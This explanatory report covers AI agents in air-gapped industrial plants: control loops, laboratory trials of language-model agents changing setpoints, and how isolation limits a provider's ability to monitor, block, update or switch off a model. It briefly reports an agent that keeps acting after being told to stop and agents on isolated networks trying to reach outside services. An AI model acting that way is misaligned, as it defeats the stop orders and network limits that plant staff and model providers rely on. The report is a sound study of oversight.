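# Oversight of AI Agents Running Air-Gapped Inside Industrial Plants

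## How industrial plants are controlled, and where an AI agent fits

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Refineries, waterworks, power stations and factories all rely on it. Some of them now run AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. A few keep the agent on their own machines behind an air gap, meaning that those machines have no network connection to the outside and data gets in or out only on media that somebody carries. The company that trained the model can ordinarily see something of how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it, but it can do neither when the model runs behind an air gap.

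### A reactor with a cooling loop

A small chemical plant, invented for this example along with all its numbers, makes resin in a stirred steel vessel. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water carries away through a jacket around the vessel. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so if the cooling fails, the temperature rises faster and faster. The recipe calls for 80 °C.

A sensor in the vessel measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and commands an actuator, in this case a motorised valve on the water line. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A typical plant contains many control loops.

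The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC: a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again, many times a second. For the cooling valve the program might come down to one line of arithmetic:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (T − S) + 0.5 × A

Here T is the measured temperature, S the setpoint, and A the accumulated error, meaning degrees above the setpoint multiplied by the minutes spent there. Suppose the vessel has been at 82 °C for four minutes. The middle term is 10 and A is 8, which makes the last term 4, so the valve is 54% open. The last term makes the controller respond more strongly the longer an error lasts. It also gives the controller a memory, which engineers call its state, so the valve position at 82 °C can differ depending on A. With the same T, S and A, any identical controller will always open the valve to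 54%, and an engineer can check the calculation by hand.

The control-room operator, who runs the process on shift, works from a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). It shows the temperature, the valve position and any alarms, but not these calculations, and the operator can enter a new setpoint on it. In the resin plant, an alarm sounds at 88 °C. A database called the historian records measurements and commands with their times, and people check it when a batch comes out wrong.

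The safety instrumented system is separate from all this and has its own thermometer, logic and valves. At 95 °C it shuts off the feed of raw material and opens an emergency cooling line, regardless of what the controller is doing. Engineers historically air-gapped such systems even from the rest of the plant's controls, though NIST notes that some modern ones exchange data with those controls. The system's job is narrow. If somebody sets the reactor to 90 °C by mistake, the alarm sounds and the batch may spoil, but the safety instrumented system does nothing because 90 °C is below its limit.

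### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into six levels, from the valve up to head office. The scheme came out of Purdue University in the early 1990s. According to Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, it was intended as a guide to good practice for the relationship between control systems and business networks, not as a security model, although security people have used it as one ever since.

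CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts applications of AI by the same levels. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security bodies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security firms contributed. The document has no legal force, and its disclaimer describes every action taken under it as voluntary. The last column below follows its examples.

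| Level | What it does | In the resin plant | AI found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Measures and moves things | Thermometer, cooling valve | Mostly a source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Runs one process or machine automatically | The PLC that holds 80 °C | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervisory | Lets people watch and steer one process | The reactor's screen and alarms | Models that catch early signs of equipment trouble |
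| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Supports the whole site | The historian | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions |
| 4: Business networks | Serves office staff at the site | Order and shift planning | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data |
| 5: Enterprise networks | Serves the whole company | Billing and email at head office | As at Level 4 |

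Predictive models mostly run at Levels 0 to 3. They are trained on sensor records and output a number or a label, such as a warning that a generator will probably fail within 30 days. Language models mostly run at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. An agent that can move the reactor's setpoint is an exception, because it is a language model running at Level 2 or 3, and its mistakes reach Level 1 within seconds.

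Some engineers consider the model obsolete. Mathezer recounts that at an industry conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of office and plant networks had made it so. Joel Langill conceded that this was probably true of the network architecture but defended the layering, because it shows how the pieces of a plant are supposed to work together. Langill's point is the useful one for judging an agent, since the levels show how many steps separate a bad output from a valve.

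### Why plants isolate their networks

The reasons for isolation predate AI. Isolation helps protect control systems whose defects can no longer be repaired. These systems are hard to update because the plant often can't interrupt them. The resin plant, for example, cannot reboot its controller during a hot reaction. According to NIST, plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed. Components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years and whole systems sometimes for more than 20, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Much of the older hardware also lacks encryption and has only limited means of checking who sent a command because, as Krans and Idzikowski (2026) point out in *Agentic AI in OT*, its designers assumed an isolated network.

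Plants also keep agents on site to protect trade secrets. A competitor who had the resin plant's temperature and flow records would have much of the recipe. CISA and its partners warn that such measurements can reveal intellectual property, and that a model trained on them may retain them long after the plant would have discarded them. Krans and Idzikowski write that keeping an agent on site costs more and takes more work, but keeps the data inside the plant's security boundary.

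Despite these reasons for isolation, air-gapped plants are a minority, and even they vary in how isolated they are. Mathezer writes that a true gap between Levels 3 and 4 seldom exists, and that most plants put firewalls and a buffer network there instead. Some plants lack even those protections. In *Controlling network access to ICS systems*, from which the nine agencies took their version of the Purdue levels, Santander Pelaez (2023) searched the public internet and found 499 control screens open to anybody, along with 25,234 devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol.

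### What an agent is, and how it changes a value

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". This scaffolding is also called the harness. The model only turns text into more text. According to *Agent harnesses*, documentation from the software company Modular, the harness keeps the record of the conversation, offers the model a list of tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to call the model again or stop.

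A few borderline cases clarify the definition. A chatbot that explains the pump manual is not an agent because it has no tools. A language model that queries the historian, follows up on what it finds and writes a report is an agent, although it changes nothing in the plant. NIST's inquiry excludes such systems because it covers only those able to make lasting changes outside themselves. A neural network that makes small adjustments to the reactor's setpoint every minute changes a good deal in the plant, but it is not an agent as the term is used here because it contains no language model. It would qualify under CISA's looser definition of an agent. The same CISA document's concept of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs. By that standard, the resin plant's existing controller also counts as AI.

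*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes about the simplest agent that can do anything in a plant, connected to a real Siemens PLC on a test bench. Here is how that agent would handle one request if the test bench were the resin plant, with the vessel steady at 80 °C.

1. The control-room operator types: "Lower the reactor temperature by 2 degrees."
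2. The harness joins that sentence to its standing instructions. These include a dictionary of the plant variables within the agent's reach, with the name, address and data type of each, and a description of three tools: read a value, write a value, adjust a value by some amount. All of this goes to the model as text.
3. The model returns a short piece of structured text that names the adjust tool, the setpoint and the amount, −2. Nothing in the plant has changed yet.
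4. The harness runs the tool, which is an ordinary small program. The program connects to the PLC over OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data with industrial machines, reads 80, subtracts 2 and writes 78. Hofmann and colleagues gave the subtraction to the program so that the model would not have to do sums.
5. On its next cycle the controller finds S = 78 while T is still 80. The middle term of its formula goes from 0 to 10, and the cooling valve opens by ten percentage points.
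6. The harness adds the tool's result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model either tells the control-room operator that the setpoint is now 78 °C or asks for another tool, perhaps to read the temperature.

Larger systems run the same loop with more software around it. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory, built at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, in which each machine has its own tool server. Only that server holds the machine's network address. The model gets each tool's name, a description and the format of a valid call. Before every call, another program removes the tools that make no physical sense at that moment, such as an inspection tool when no part is loaded.

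At step 3, a language model can make errors that a controller cannot. Hofmann and colleagues gave five models 50 commands each. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out 48 or 49 correctly, but they run over the internet, so an air-gapped plant can't use them. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each carried out 45 correctly. Most of the errors were lost minus signs. For example, GPT-5 raised a motor's speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 when told to "drop" it 5. Newer models presumably make fewer errors. Still, a lost minus sign in the resin plant would change the setpoint to 82 °C instead of 78 °C, and every later step would work correctly but use the wrong number.

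A controller gives the same output for the same input and state, while a language model may not. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A plant could turn off most of that randomness, but the model would still be less predictable than a controller because its input is ordinary language. "Drop the speed 5" and "drop the speed by 5" are different inputs, and nobody can work out in advance what the model will do with each.

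The same openness is the reason for wanting an agent. A fixed program can handle only the faults its programmers anticipated. Köhle and colleagues tested their agents on a conveyor that signalled success when the plate on it had not moved. One of their three designs, in which a central agent directs the others, routed plates around the blocked stretch in all ten runs without any instructions for such a fault. The test was a simulation of a line that sets wooden blocks on plates, so a wrong guess could do no damage. The risk is greater with a hot reactor, and official advice is cautious. The nine agencies would limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, deals with office IT and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive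 tasks. A strict reading of that advice would rule out letting an agent change the setpoint.

### Who is involved

The provider is the company that trained the model, such as Google, Anthropic or Alibaba. An integrator installs the agent, writes or configures the harness and connects it to the plant's systems. The plant owner is the company that runs the plant and decides to deploy the agent. The control-room operator is the person who works with the agent on shift, though official guidance often uses "operators" to mean companies. One company may fill two of these roles, as when a plant owner's own engineers do the integration. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and control-room staff are already trying out AI tools on their own initiative, often without clear rules from the company. In those cases, the integrator may be an individual employee.

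When an agent runs over the internet, every request in step 2 goes to computers that the provider controls or can at least set terms for. The provider can look for misuse, refuse a request, suspend a customer who breaks its usage policy, correct a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. In an air-gapped plant, the model is a file on a local machine, and step 2 happens entirely on site. With an open-weight model, the provider may not even know the plant exists. Köhle and colleagues ran their factory on Gemma 4, which Google releases under a licence that lets anyone download and use it.

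Plant owners have good reasons to want an air-gapped agent. CISA and its partners encourage them to ask whether a vendor's AI can work on the premises without continuous internet access. This is sound security advice, but following it leaves the provider unable to see what the agent does. Suppose the resin plant's agent drops a minus sign at three in the morning, the vessel settles at 82 °C and the batch comes out wrong. Who watches the agent, who reports what happened, and who enforces the rules on its use?

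## What language-model agents have done in plants so far

As of late 2026, agents in working plants mostly watch, explain and recommend. Agents that change setpoints or run machines do so almost entirely in laboratories and simulations. Several of those experiments used models that run on the provider's computers, which an air-gapped plant cannot reach.

| What the agent may do | Example in the resin plant | Where this stands in late 2026 |
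|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Explains what an alarm means | On sale; daily use is likely but poorly documented |
| Advise | Suggests cleaning the cooling jacket | In early use, with some products awaiting release |
| Write engineering files or controller code | Drafts a new version of the PLC's program | On trial with individual engineers; measured only in laboratories and simulations |
| Change setpoints | Moves the reactor from 80 °C to 78 °C | Test bench and simulation |
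| Run equipment | Starts pumps and opens valves in sequence | Laboratory and simulation |

### Answers and advice

Krans and Idzikowski, who work for an integrator, say most industrial deployments of agents are still in their earliest phase, in which the agent monitors conditions and flags anomalies for a person to review. In their typical case, an agent detects that a machine's failures follow the number of cycles it has run rather than the time elapsed, and recommends scheduling maintenance by cycles. A person looks at the evidence and decides. The resin plant's agent might similarly detect that the cooling valve has to open a little wider each week to hold 80 °C, and suggest that the jacket needs cleaning. If the agent is wrong, the plant pays for an unnecessary cleaning.

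Control-system vendors offer agents with about the same authority. Emerson's *Ovation AI Agents*, a product page from a large supplier to power stations and waterworks, describes one that follows a start-up or shutdown sequence, detects and explains stalls, and recommends what to do next. According to the page, operators stay "firmly in control", and some of the agents have yet to be released. Such advice carries more risk than advice about maintenance, because a control-room operator may have little time to check it during a start-up, and opening a valve on bad advice has the same effect as the agent opening it directly.

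Emerson's products may not be agents in the sense used here. Emerson describes them as applying "advanced analytics and machine learning" to plant data, which does not require a language model. Calling a product an "agent" currently helps sell it, so buyers have to ask what technology it uses.

Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, gives the most prominent example of a leading provider's model running on a manufacturer's own premises. Sambi, a Google vice-president, quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, as saying that Gemini has "significantly improved our global manufacturing". The model runs locally and analyses sensor data for predictive maintenance and quality control. The quotation describes analysis rather than control and contains no mention of tools or actions, so there may be no agent involved. Google sells the system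 in air-gapped and connected versions. Sambi does not say which version Samsung SDS uses and gives no figures for the improvement.

Two other examples show where vendors are heading. NVIDIA (2026) has published a blueprint, a reference design others can build from, for coordinating several agents that investigate production problems. It is evidence of what NVIDIA hopes to sell chips for, but little evidence of what plants have installed. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) reports on a working factory where the AI ranges from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems. The factory is a showcase for its owner, Rockwell Automation, which sells control systems.

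### Engineering files and controller code

Files written by an agent change nothing in the plant until somebody loads them, which leaves time to check them. A University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), measured how much correction such files need. Xia's agents read the documentation of 20 industrial components, such as sensors and controllers, and turned it into a standard machine-readable description of each. Seven people then checked the 2,259 resulting entries. With the best model, 79% were usable without correction.

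That would save a lot of typing, but about one in five entries still needed work, and a person has to find them. A wrong unit in the resin plant's files could be serious. If a thermometer's description lists Fahrenheit but the device reports Celsius, every program that relies on the description will get the temperature wrong.

Controller code can be tested more strictly, because software can check whether a program is valid before anyone runs it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier system, LLM4PLC, that generates PLC programs from ordinary language and feeds the errors a verifier finds back to the model until the code improves. A verifier can catch a program that breaks the rules of the language or violates a property an engineer has written down, but it can't catch a mistake in the request itself, such as an engineer asking for 90 °C when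 they wanted 80 °C.

Engineers also tune controllers by adjusting the constants in their formulas, such as the 5 and the 0.5 in the resin plant's controller. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language-model agents on a line that carries a thin film over motor-driven rollers. The wrong tension wrinkles or damages the film.

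The agents never move a roller themselves. They propose new constants, and ordinary software tries these out in a simulation. A proposal passes only if it meets three conditions:

- The motor commands stay within limits, both in size and in how fast they change.
- The simulated line tracks its targets better than before.
- The worst error stays within a tolerance when the software varies the physical constants of the simulated line.

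Two rounds of changes cut the typical tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons. In a second scenario, in which the line sped up tenfold, three rounds cut it from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons. A standard advanced controller had errors of 1.62 and 1.01 newtons in the two scenarios, though it apparently did not go through the same rounds of retuning.

The "real" line in Li and colleagues' tests was a second simulation, although their abstract describes validation with a "lab-scale" system. They list hardware tests as future work. They made the check harder by giving the two simulations physical constants that differed by 8 to 50%, but both simulations used the same equations, which assume that the film never slips on the rollers. A change that would make a real film slip could therefore pass this check every time. The paper also does not name the language model, so a plant owner cannot tell whether it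 would run on site.

*AI Agents for Air-Gapped Industrial Environments* (Lee, 2026) is the one first-hand account of agent work on closed networks. Hoseong Lee, a software engineer in aerospace, describes field-testing several agent harnesses. The article's example is engineering design, in which an agent carries work back and forth between a program that draws a part and another that tests its strength. Lee found that harnesses built around one provider's models tended to be too heavy for other models, and that a manufacturer's realistic starting point is a small open-weight model from the Gemma or Qwen families.

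Lee also found that agents on isolated networks frequently try to install software packages from the internet or call outside services. The air gap makes these attempts fail, so they only waste computing time. Lee's remedy is to add a few lines to the agent's standing instructions telling it that it has no connection, but the model can ignore them. A model that learned from work on connected computers will propose steps suited to those computers, and somebody in the plant has to notice when the steps don't suit an isolated network.

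Lee does not say how many trials there were or name any sites. The article recommends a harness called goose and appeared on the website of the foundation that manages goose. It is still useful as an experienced engineer's opinion.

### Changing setpoints

The experiment most relevant to the resin plant used a simulation of a very similar reactor. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a stirred vessel with a cooling jacket and ordinary controllers for temperature, liquid level and inflow, then introduced faults and let language-model agents choose new setpoints.

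Conventional software detects the fault. One agent picks an operating state to aim for, and another proposes setpoints to get there. A simulation tests the proposal, and rule-based code rejects it if the reactor breaks a limit or takes too long to recover. The agents then receive an explanation of what went wrong and can retry up to five times. If those retries fail, a fixed program takes over.

Two OpenAI models each faced three faults, with ten runs per fault. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Most of the difference came from one fault, a cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini dealt with it in all ten runs, after about two rejected proposals on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and in most of the others it kept making unacceptable proposals until its attempts ran out. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fixed program had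 to step in, even if the reactor kept working, so a failure does not necessarily mean that anything overheated.

The same study included a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, where the agents switched pumps and valves on and off. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. Those totals apparently include ten runs without any fault, so GPT-4o-mini would have succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with faults. It always switched on everything that was needed, but when the main pump was degraded, it kept switching that pump on too, even though the plan had already routed the liquid around it.

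A single proposal took about two seconds, but a full run on the reactor took 52 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini, including the simulation and any retries. If the resin plant's cooling failed and the vessel warmed by 5 °C a minute, its temperature would rise more than 4 °C in 52 seconds, over half the way from 80 °C to the alarm at 88 °C. Vyas and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for slow processes but rule out the method where a response is needed in milliseconds.

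Two features of the test made the agents' job easier than it would be in a plant. The agents received a diagnosis of the fault instead of having to work it out from the readings, and the simulation already contained every fault that occurred. A simulation cannot test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled, which is when a plant would most want help. Both models ran in the cloud. Vyas and colleagues write that industrial use would require models on the premises, but they did not test any.

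The closest thing to a physical trial is still Hofmann and colleagues' test bench, where a model wrote values to a real PLC and sometimes omitted a minus sign.

### Running equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz replaced the conventional controller with GPT-3.5, running in the cloud. The model set the power of two small laboratory heaters to keep the average temperature steady while a fan blew on one of them. It missed the target by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller.

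It was also very slow. Each decision took 34 seconds on average, and the slowest took 73. This was partly because the heaters kept heating while the model worked, so the temperatures it had started from were out of date by the time it had an answer. That led to more rejected proposals and more waiting. For the rest of their tests, the researchers built a simulation that, unlike a real reactor, they could pause while the model caught up.

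The models also made errors in physics. One calculation left out heat loss to the room, and another used a single large step where the equations needed many small ones. One model's forecast drifted 3.3 degrees from the correct value over 30 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that conventional control is still better where delay matters, and suggest using agents as advisers at first.

Language models are better suited to running a sequence of machine steps than to holding a temperature, because each step can wait for the previous one. Xia tested agents on such sequences on a real production line in a Stuttgart laboratory, with people watching throughout. The agents were given 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of the plans they produced ran successfully and achieved their purpose.

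In a second test, of single decisions, Xia showed several models 100 sequences of events from the line and compared the command each model chose with the correct one. About two-thirds of the cases were routine, and the rest were exceptions, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. GPT-4o was right in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions. In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. One model instead chose to run the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. This might have worked, but it would have been dangerous if someone had already reached in to free the part.

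This matters because a fixed program already handles routine cases well. Xia likewise argues that ordinary PLC control is more efficient and reliable than agents for simple, repetitive work.

Köhle and colleagues give a closer look at exceptions, using a simulated factory where agents assemble wooden blocks on plates. They compared three designs: a central agent directing the others, agents for each machine sending messages to one another, and a single agent controlling everything. Each design attempted nine tasks ten times, for 270 runs in all. The average success rates were 87%, 93% and 93%, respectively. All three designs completed the five easiest tasks every time, and they differed mainly on three tasks with a hidden fault. The table shows successes out of ten for those three tasks.

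| Hidden fault | Central agent directs | Agents message each other | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks in one assembly machine are defective | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| An assembly machine reports success but places no blocks | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| A conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Across these three tasks, the designs succeeded in 19, 24 and 24 of 30 runs. No design did well on all three, so a plant owner who chose the design that handled a blocked conveyor would get the one that was worst with defective parts. With defective parts, the central agent sent work back and forth between assembly and inspection until the run timed out, after more than 17 minutes on average, and never tried the other assembly machine.

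Some of the success was due to ordinary software. A separate program tracked where every plate was and gave the model an up-to-date list before each decision. When the researchers took that list away from the single agent, its success with the blocked conveyor fell from four runs in ten to two in ten, because it could no longer tell a broken machine from its own errors in tracking the plates.

This is still the most informative of the experiments for an air-gapped plant, because the model ran locally. A version of Gemma 4 with about 31 billion parameters, compressed to 20 gigabytes, ran on one workstation graphics card. Orders took about three to six minutes to complete on average, depending on the design. Köhle and colleagues also suggest a more cautious arrangement, in which the agents would write files instead of running equipment. They would work out a sequence in simulation, and an engineer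 would approve it before it reached real machines.

### How far on-site models lag behind hosted ones

An air-gapped plant can run only models that fit its hardware and that it can obtain as files or buy as a sealed system. Like Hofmann and colleagues, two of the other studies tested both hosted and open-weight models on the same tasks.

| Task | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
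| Choose the right command in 100 cases (Xia) | GPT-4o: 81 | Llama 3 70B: 75; Qwen2 7B: 65; Llama 3 8B: 37 |
| The same cases after extra training (Xia) | GPT-4o: 100 | Llama 3 70B: 95; Qwen2 7B: 97; Llama 3 8B: 96 |
| Find a valid route through a diagram of 25 states (Vyas and Mercangöz) | GPT-4o: 100% | Llama 3.2 3B: 30% |
| Hold two simulated heaters at a target; average error in degrees (Vyas and Mercangöz) | GPT-3.5: 0.62; GPT-4o: 0.82 | Llama 3.2: 1.88; Llama 3 8B: 2.12 |

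The largest gaps come from very small models. The figures after "Llama" and "Qwen2" give the number of parameters in billions, and in the heater test the Llama models ran on an RTX 4060, a graphics card made for gaming computers. The conventional controller's error in that simulation was 0.21 degrees, lower than that of every language model in the table. The 70-billion-parameter Llama came within six cases of GPT-4o. Plant owners can pay for larger models, up to a point, though Lee observes that manufacturers' budgets tend to favour small ones.

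Extra training almost closed the gap in Xia's test, raising Llama 3 8B's score on exceptions from 3% to 91%. This is encouraging for isolated plants, where a small model that knows one production line may be enough. But the training examples came from running the same system, so the test could not show how the models would respond to something truly new. Xia recommends such training only where engineers can describe the range of situations the model will meet. One open-weight model still scored only 45% after the training.

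Most of these models are old, and newer hosted and local models are better. The most recent comparison, by Hofmann and colleagues, found a difference of three or four commands in 50. Köhle and colleagues did not run a hosted model on their factory, so their results show that a local model can do the work, but not how much performance a plant gives up by using one. An isolated plant can also run a proprietary model. Sambi announces that Google offers Gemini for fully disconnected sites, on hardware that Google supplies. A plant owner who can afford this gets a leading provider's model, and the provider still can't see what the model does.

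### Adoption figures and vendors' statements

Surveys differ widely on how common industrial AI is, partly because they measure different things. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) draws on about 1,000 people responsible for operations in 19 countries. RCR Wireless (2026), a telecoms news site, reports that 61% of organisations in the Cisco survey run AI in live operations, but only 20% call their deployments mature. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing* (2026), a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that 84% get measurable value from AI, but only 20% of uses have been scaled up. According to Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 48% of manufacturers are still only piloting AI, compared with 34% of companies across all industries.

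These figures cover all kinds of AI. A factory that uses one neural network to detect scratches on casings counts as running AI in live operations, even if it has no language model on its production line.

Most figures for agents are about future use. Analytics Insight's *AI Adoption in Manufacturing Reaches an Inflection Point in 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of 500 manufacturing professionals are "testing or planning to deploy" agents that make decisions autonomously, which combines current trials with plans. A survey covered by Industrial Equipment News found that 74% expect agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions by 2028, while only 21% say their companies are fully ready for AI. Neither result shows what share of plants use agents today, or what share run them behind an air gap.

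All of the surveyors have a commercial interest in the subject. Deloitte and Grant Thornton sell advice on AI. Cisco sells industrial networks, and 97% of its respondents expect AI to increase their need for connectivity. Rockwell Automation's *State of Smart Manufacturing Report* says that AI "has crossed the tipping point from pilot to production", which is hard to reconcile with Grant Thornton's 48%. Both may be accurate, since a company can have one system in production and ten in trials, but someone who read only Rockwell's sentence would think adoption was much further along.

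Vendors' statements about their agents' limits deserve more trust than their claims about benefits. Emerson would presumably like to advertise autonomy if customers wanted it, but it advertises that operators stay in control. Krans and Idzikowski, who install such systems and have their own services to sell, describe the same division of work. The promised benefits have no comparable support. Emerson writes that its start-up agent "ensures every startup runs faster, safer, and smarter", but gives no error rate, no comparison with an unaided crew and no named plant. Until a vendor publishes such figures, the laboratory results are the better guide to how often an agent will be wrong.

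Detailed public accounts of a language-model agent causing trouble in a working plant are hard to find. *Are Rogue AI Agents Pushing the Buttons on Your Shop Floor?* (Wilk, Scimeca and colleagues, 2026) raises the worry in the trade press, but the reports engineers learn from, which give the sequence of events and the cause, seem to be missing. One reason may be that few agents have the authority to cause much trouble. Another is that companies may not be looking. Grant Thornton found that only 7% of manufacturers have a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Bad advice is especially easy to miss. If the resin plant's agent recommends the wrong setpoint and the control-room operator enters it, the historian records a command from the operator and nothing about the agent.

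## Being cut off from the network, and being out of the provider's sight

An air gap stops data from crossing a network. Provider visibility is the provider's ability to see the agent's prompts, outputs and actions, live or afterwards, and it depends on who keeps records and who may read them. A provider can therefore have visibility on an isolated network or lack it on a connected one. People confuse air gaps with a lack of provider visibility because an air gap is the most obvious way for a provider to lose it.

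If the resin plant's agent uses an open-weight model on an office computer with an ordinary internet connection, an intruder might reach it from anywhere in the world. The company that trained the model still can't see what the agent does, because the model runs on the plant's computer and sends nothing back to the company. If the agent instead sends each request over the internet to a provider that has agreed to discard it after answering, nobody at the provider can later look up what the agent did. If the agent is behind an air gap, but its harness saves every prompt, answer and command and an engineer takes a copy to the provider once a month, the provider can't intervene while anything is happening but will eventually see the full record.

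A provider may also have partial visibility. Its software may scan conversations that its employees are not allowed to read, or the provider may receive an alert that names the kind of problem but omits the text that triggered the alert.

### Five arrangements

The table shows what the provider can do under five arrangements, as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | See use | Block it | Update the model | Switch it off | Learn from failures |
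|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with records kept (Claude Fable on standard terms) | Yes, for 30 days; staff access is restricted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, with no records kept (OpenAI with zero data retention) | Software checks requests; staff see no content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly from what the customer shares |
| On the customer's premises, run by a cloud company (Claude in an AWS AI Factory) | No | Perhaps, through AWS | Through AWS | Probably, through AWS | From what the customer shares |
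| Sealed and disconnected (Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud) | Only if the plant owner hands over logs | No | Only if somebody carries the new version in | Not remotely | From what the customer shares |
| Downloaded open-weight model (Gemma, Qwen) | Only if the plant owner hands over logs | No | Can publish a new version, which the plant owner may ignore | No | From what users report |

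Zero data retention keeps the provider from seeing much of what an agent does but leaves the provider's control intact, while an air gap removes both visibility and control. The plant owner can restore some visibility by sharing records, but the provider still needs the owner's help to act on what it learns.

Anthropic has the strictest rule on keeping records. Since 9 June 2026, it has required prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to be kept for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documented that customers had to change a setting to allow data sharing with the model's provider before they could use Fable 5. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. A small group of approved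 reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when software has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

OpenAI also keeps records for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out under an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's post *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explains how it plans to keep offering this with its most advanced models. Even without retention, the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and software there checks each request. Checking a single request can't connect it with earlier ones, so OpenAI designed a system called Private Safety Processing to do that. If the resin plant had a connected agent and used this system, it would work as follows.

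1. The agent sends a request, OpenAI's model answers it, and software checks that exchange by itself.
2. The text goes into storage that the plant owner controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds.
3. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and decides whether to act. The plant owner receives the full alert.
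5. The plant owner investigates in its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal a decision.

One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A single exchange may look harmless because the order to stop came earlier.

OpenAI promises that no person there reads the text, although software does. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what program is handling its data, can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists difficulties with such designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice.

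A provider's model can also run in the customer's own building without the provider seeing anything. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announces that customers can run Claude in their own data centres in installations called AI Factories. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS runs the equipment. Amazon states that model providers have no access to customers' content, and that the design keeps AWS's own staff out while the model is working. It names the oil company Petrobras among the organisations looking to use the service. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

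Business Quarter notes that an AI Factory keeps a link to one of AWS's ordinary cloud regions, through which AWS and the customer manage it, so it is not air-gapped. Prompts and answers still stay on the premises. A plant could therefore have an outside connection to its AI while Anthropic sees nothing of what Claude does there.

The table's entries for AWS are partly guesswork, because little is public about how AWS and Anthropic divide the provider's jobs. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* suggests that buyers ask AWS what logs leave the building, how new versions of Claude arrive and who decides when to retire an old one. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that AI Factories will offer Fable in a limited number of regions and that neither company will be able to access customers' work. Yet Anthropic's 30-day retention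 rule is supposed to apply to Fable everywhere. A plant owner should ask who keeps those records and whether anything checks them.

Google Distributed Cloud shows that an isolated site can keep good records. Sambi describes a gateway that logs every request to a model, so a plant with the air-gapped version could keep a full record of its agent's requests and the model's responses, none of which would reach Google. The gateway can also route requests to different models based on cost, speed and accuracy, so if the resin plant's agent drops a minus sign, the investigator will need to know which model produced the error.

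An open-weight model has no such gateway unless the plant owner or integrator sets one up. Two plants could run the same Gemma model on identical machines, one keeping a complete record and the other keeping none, and Google would know equally little about both.

### The dispute over keeping records

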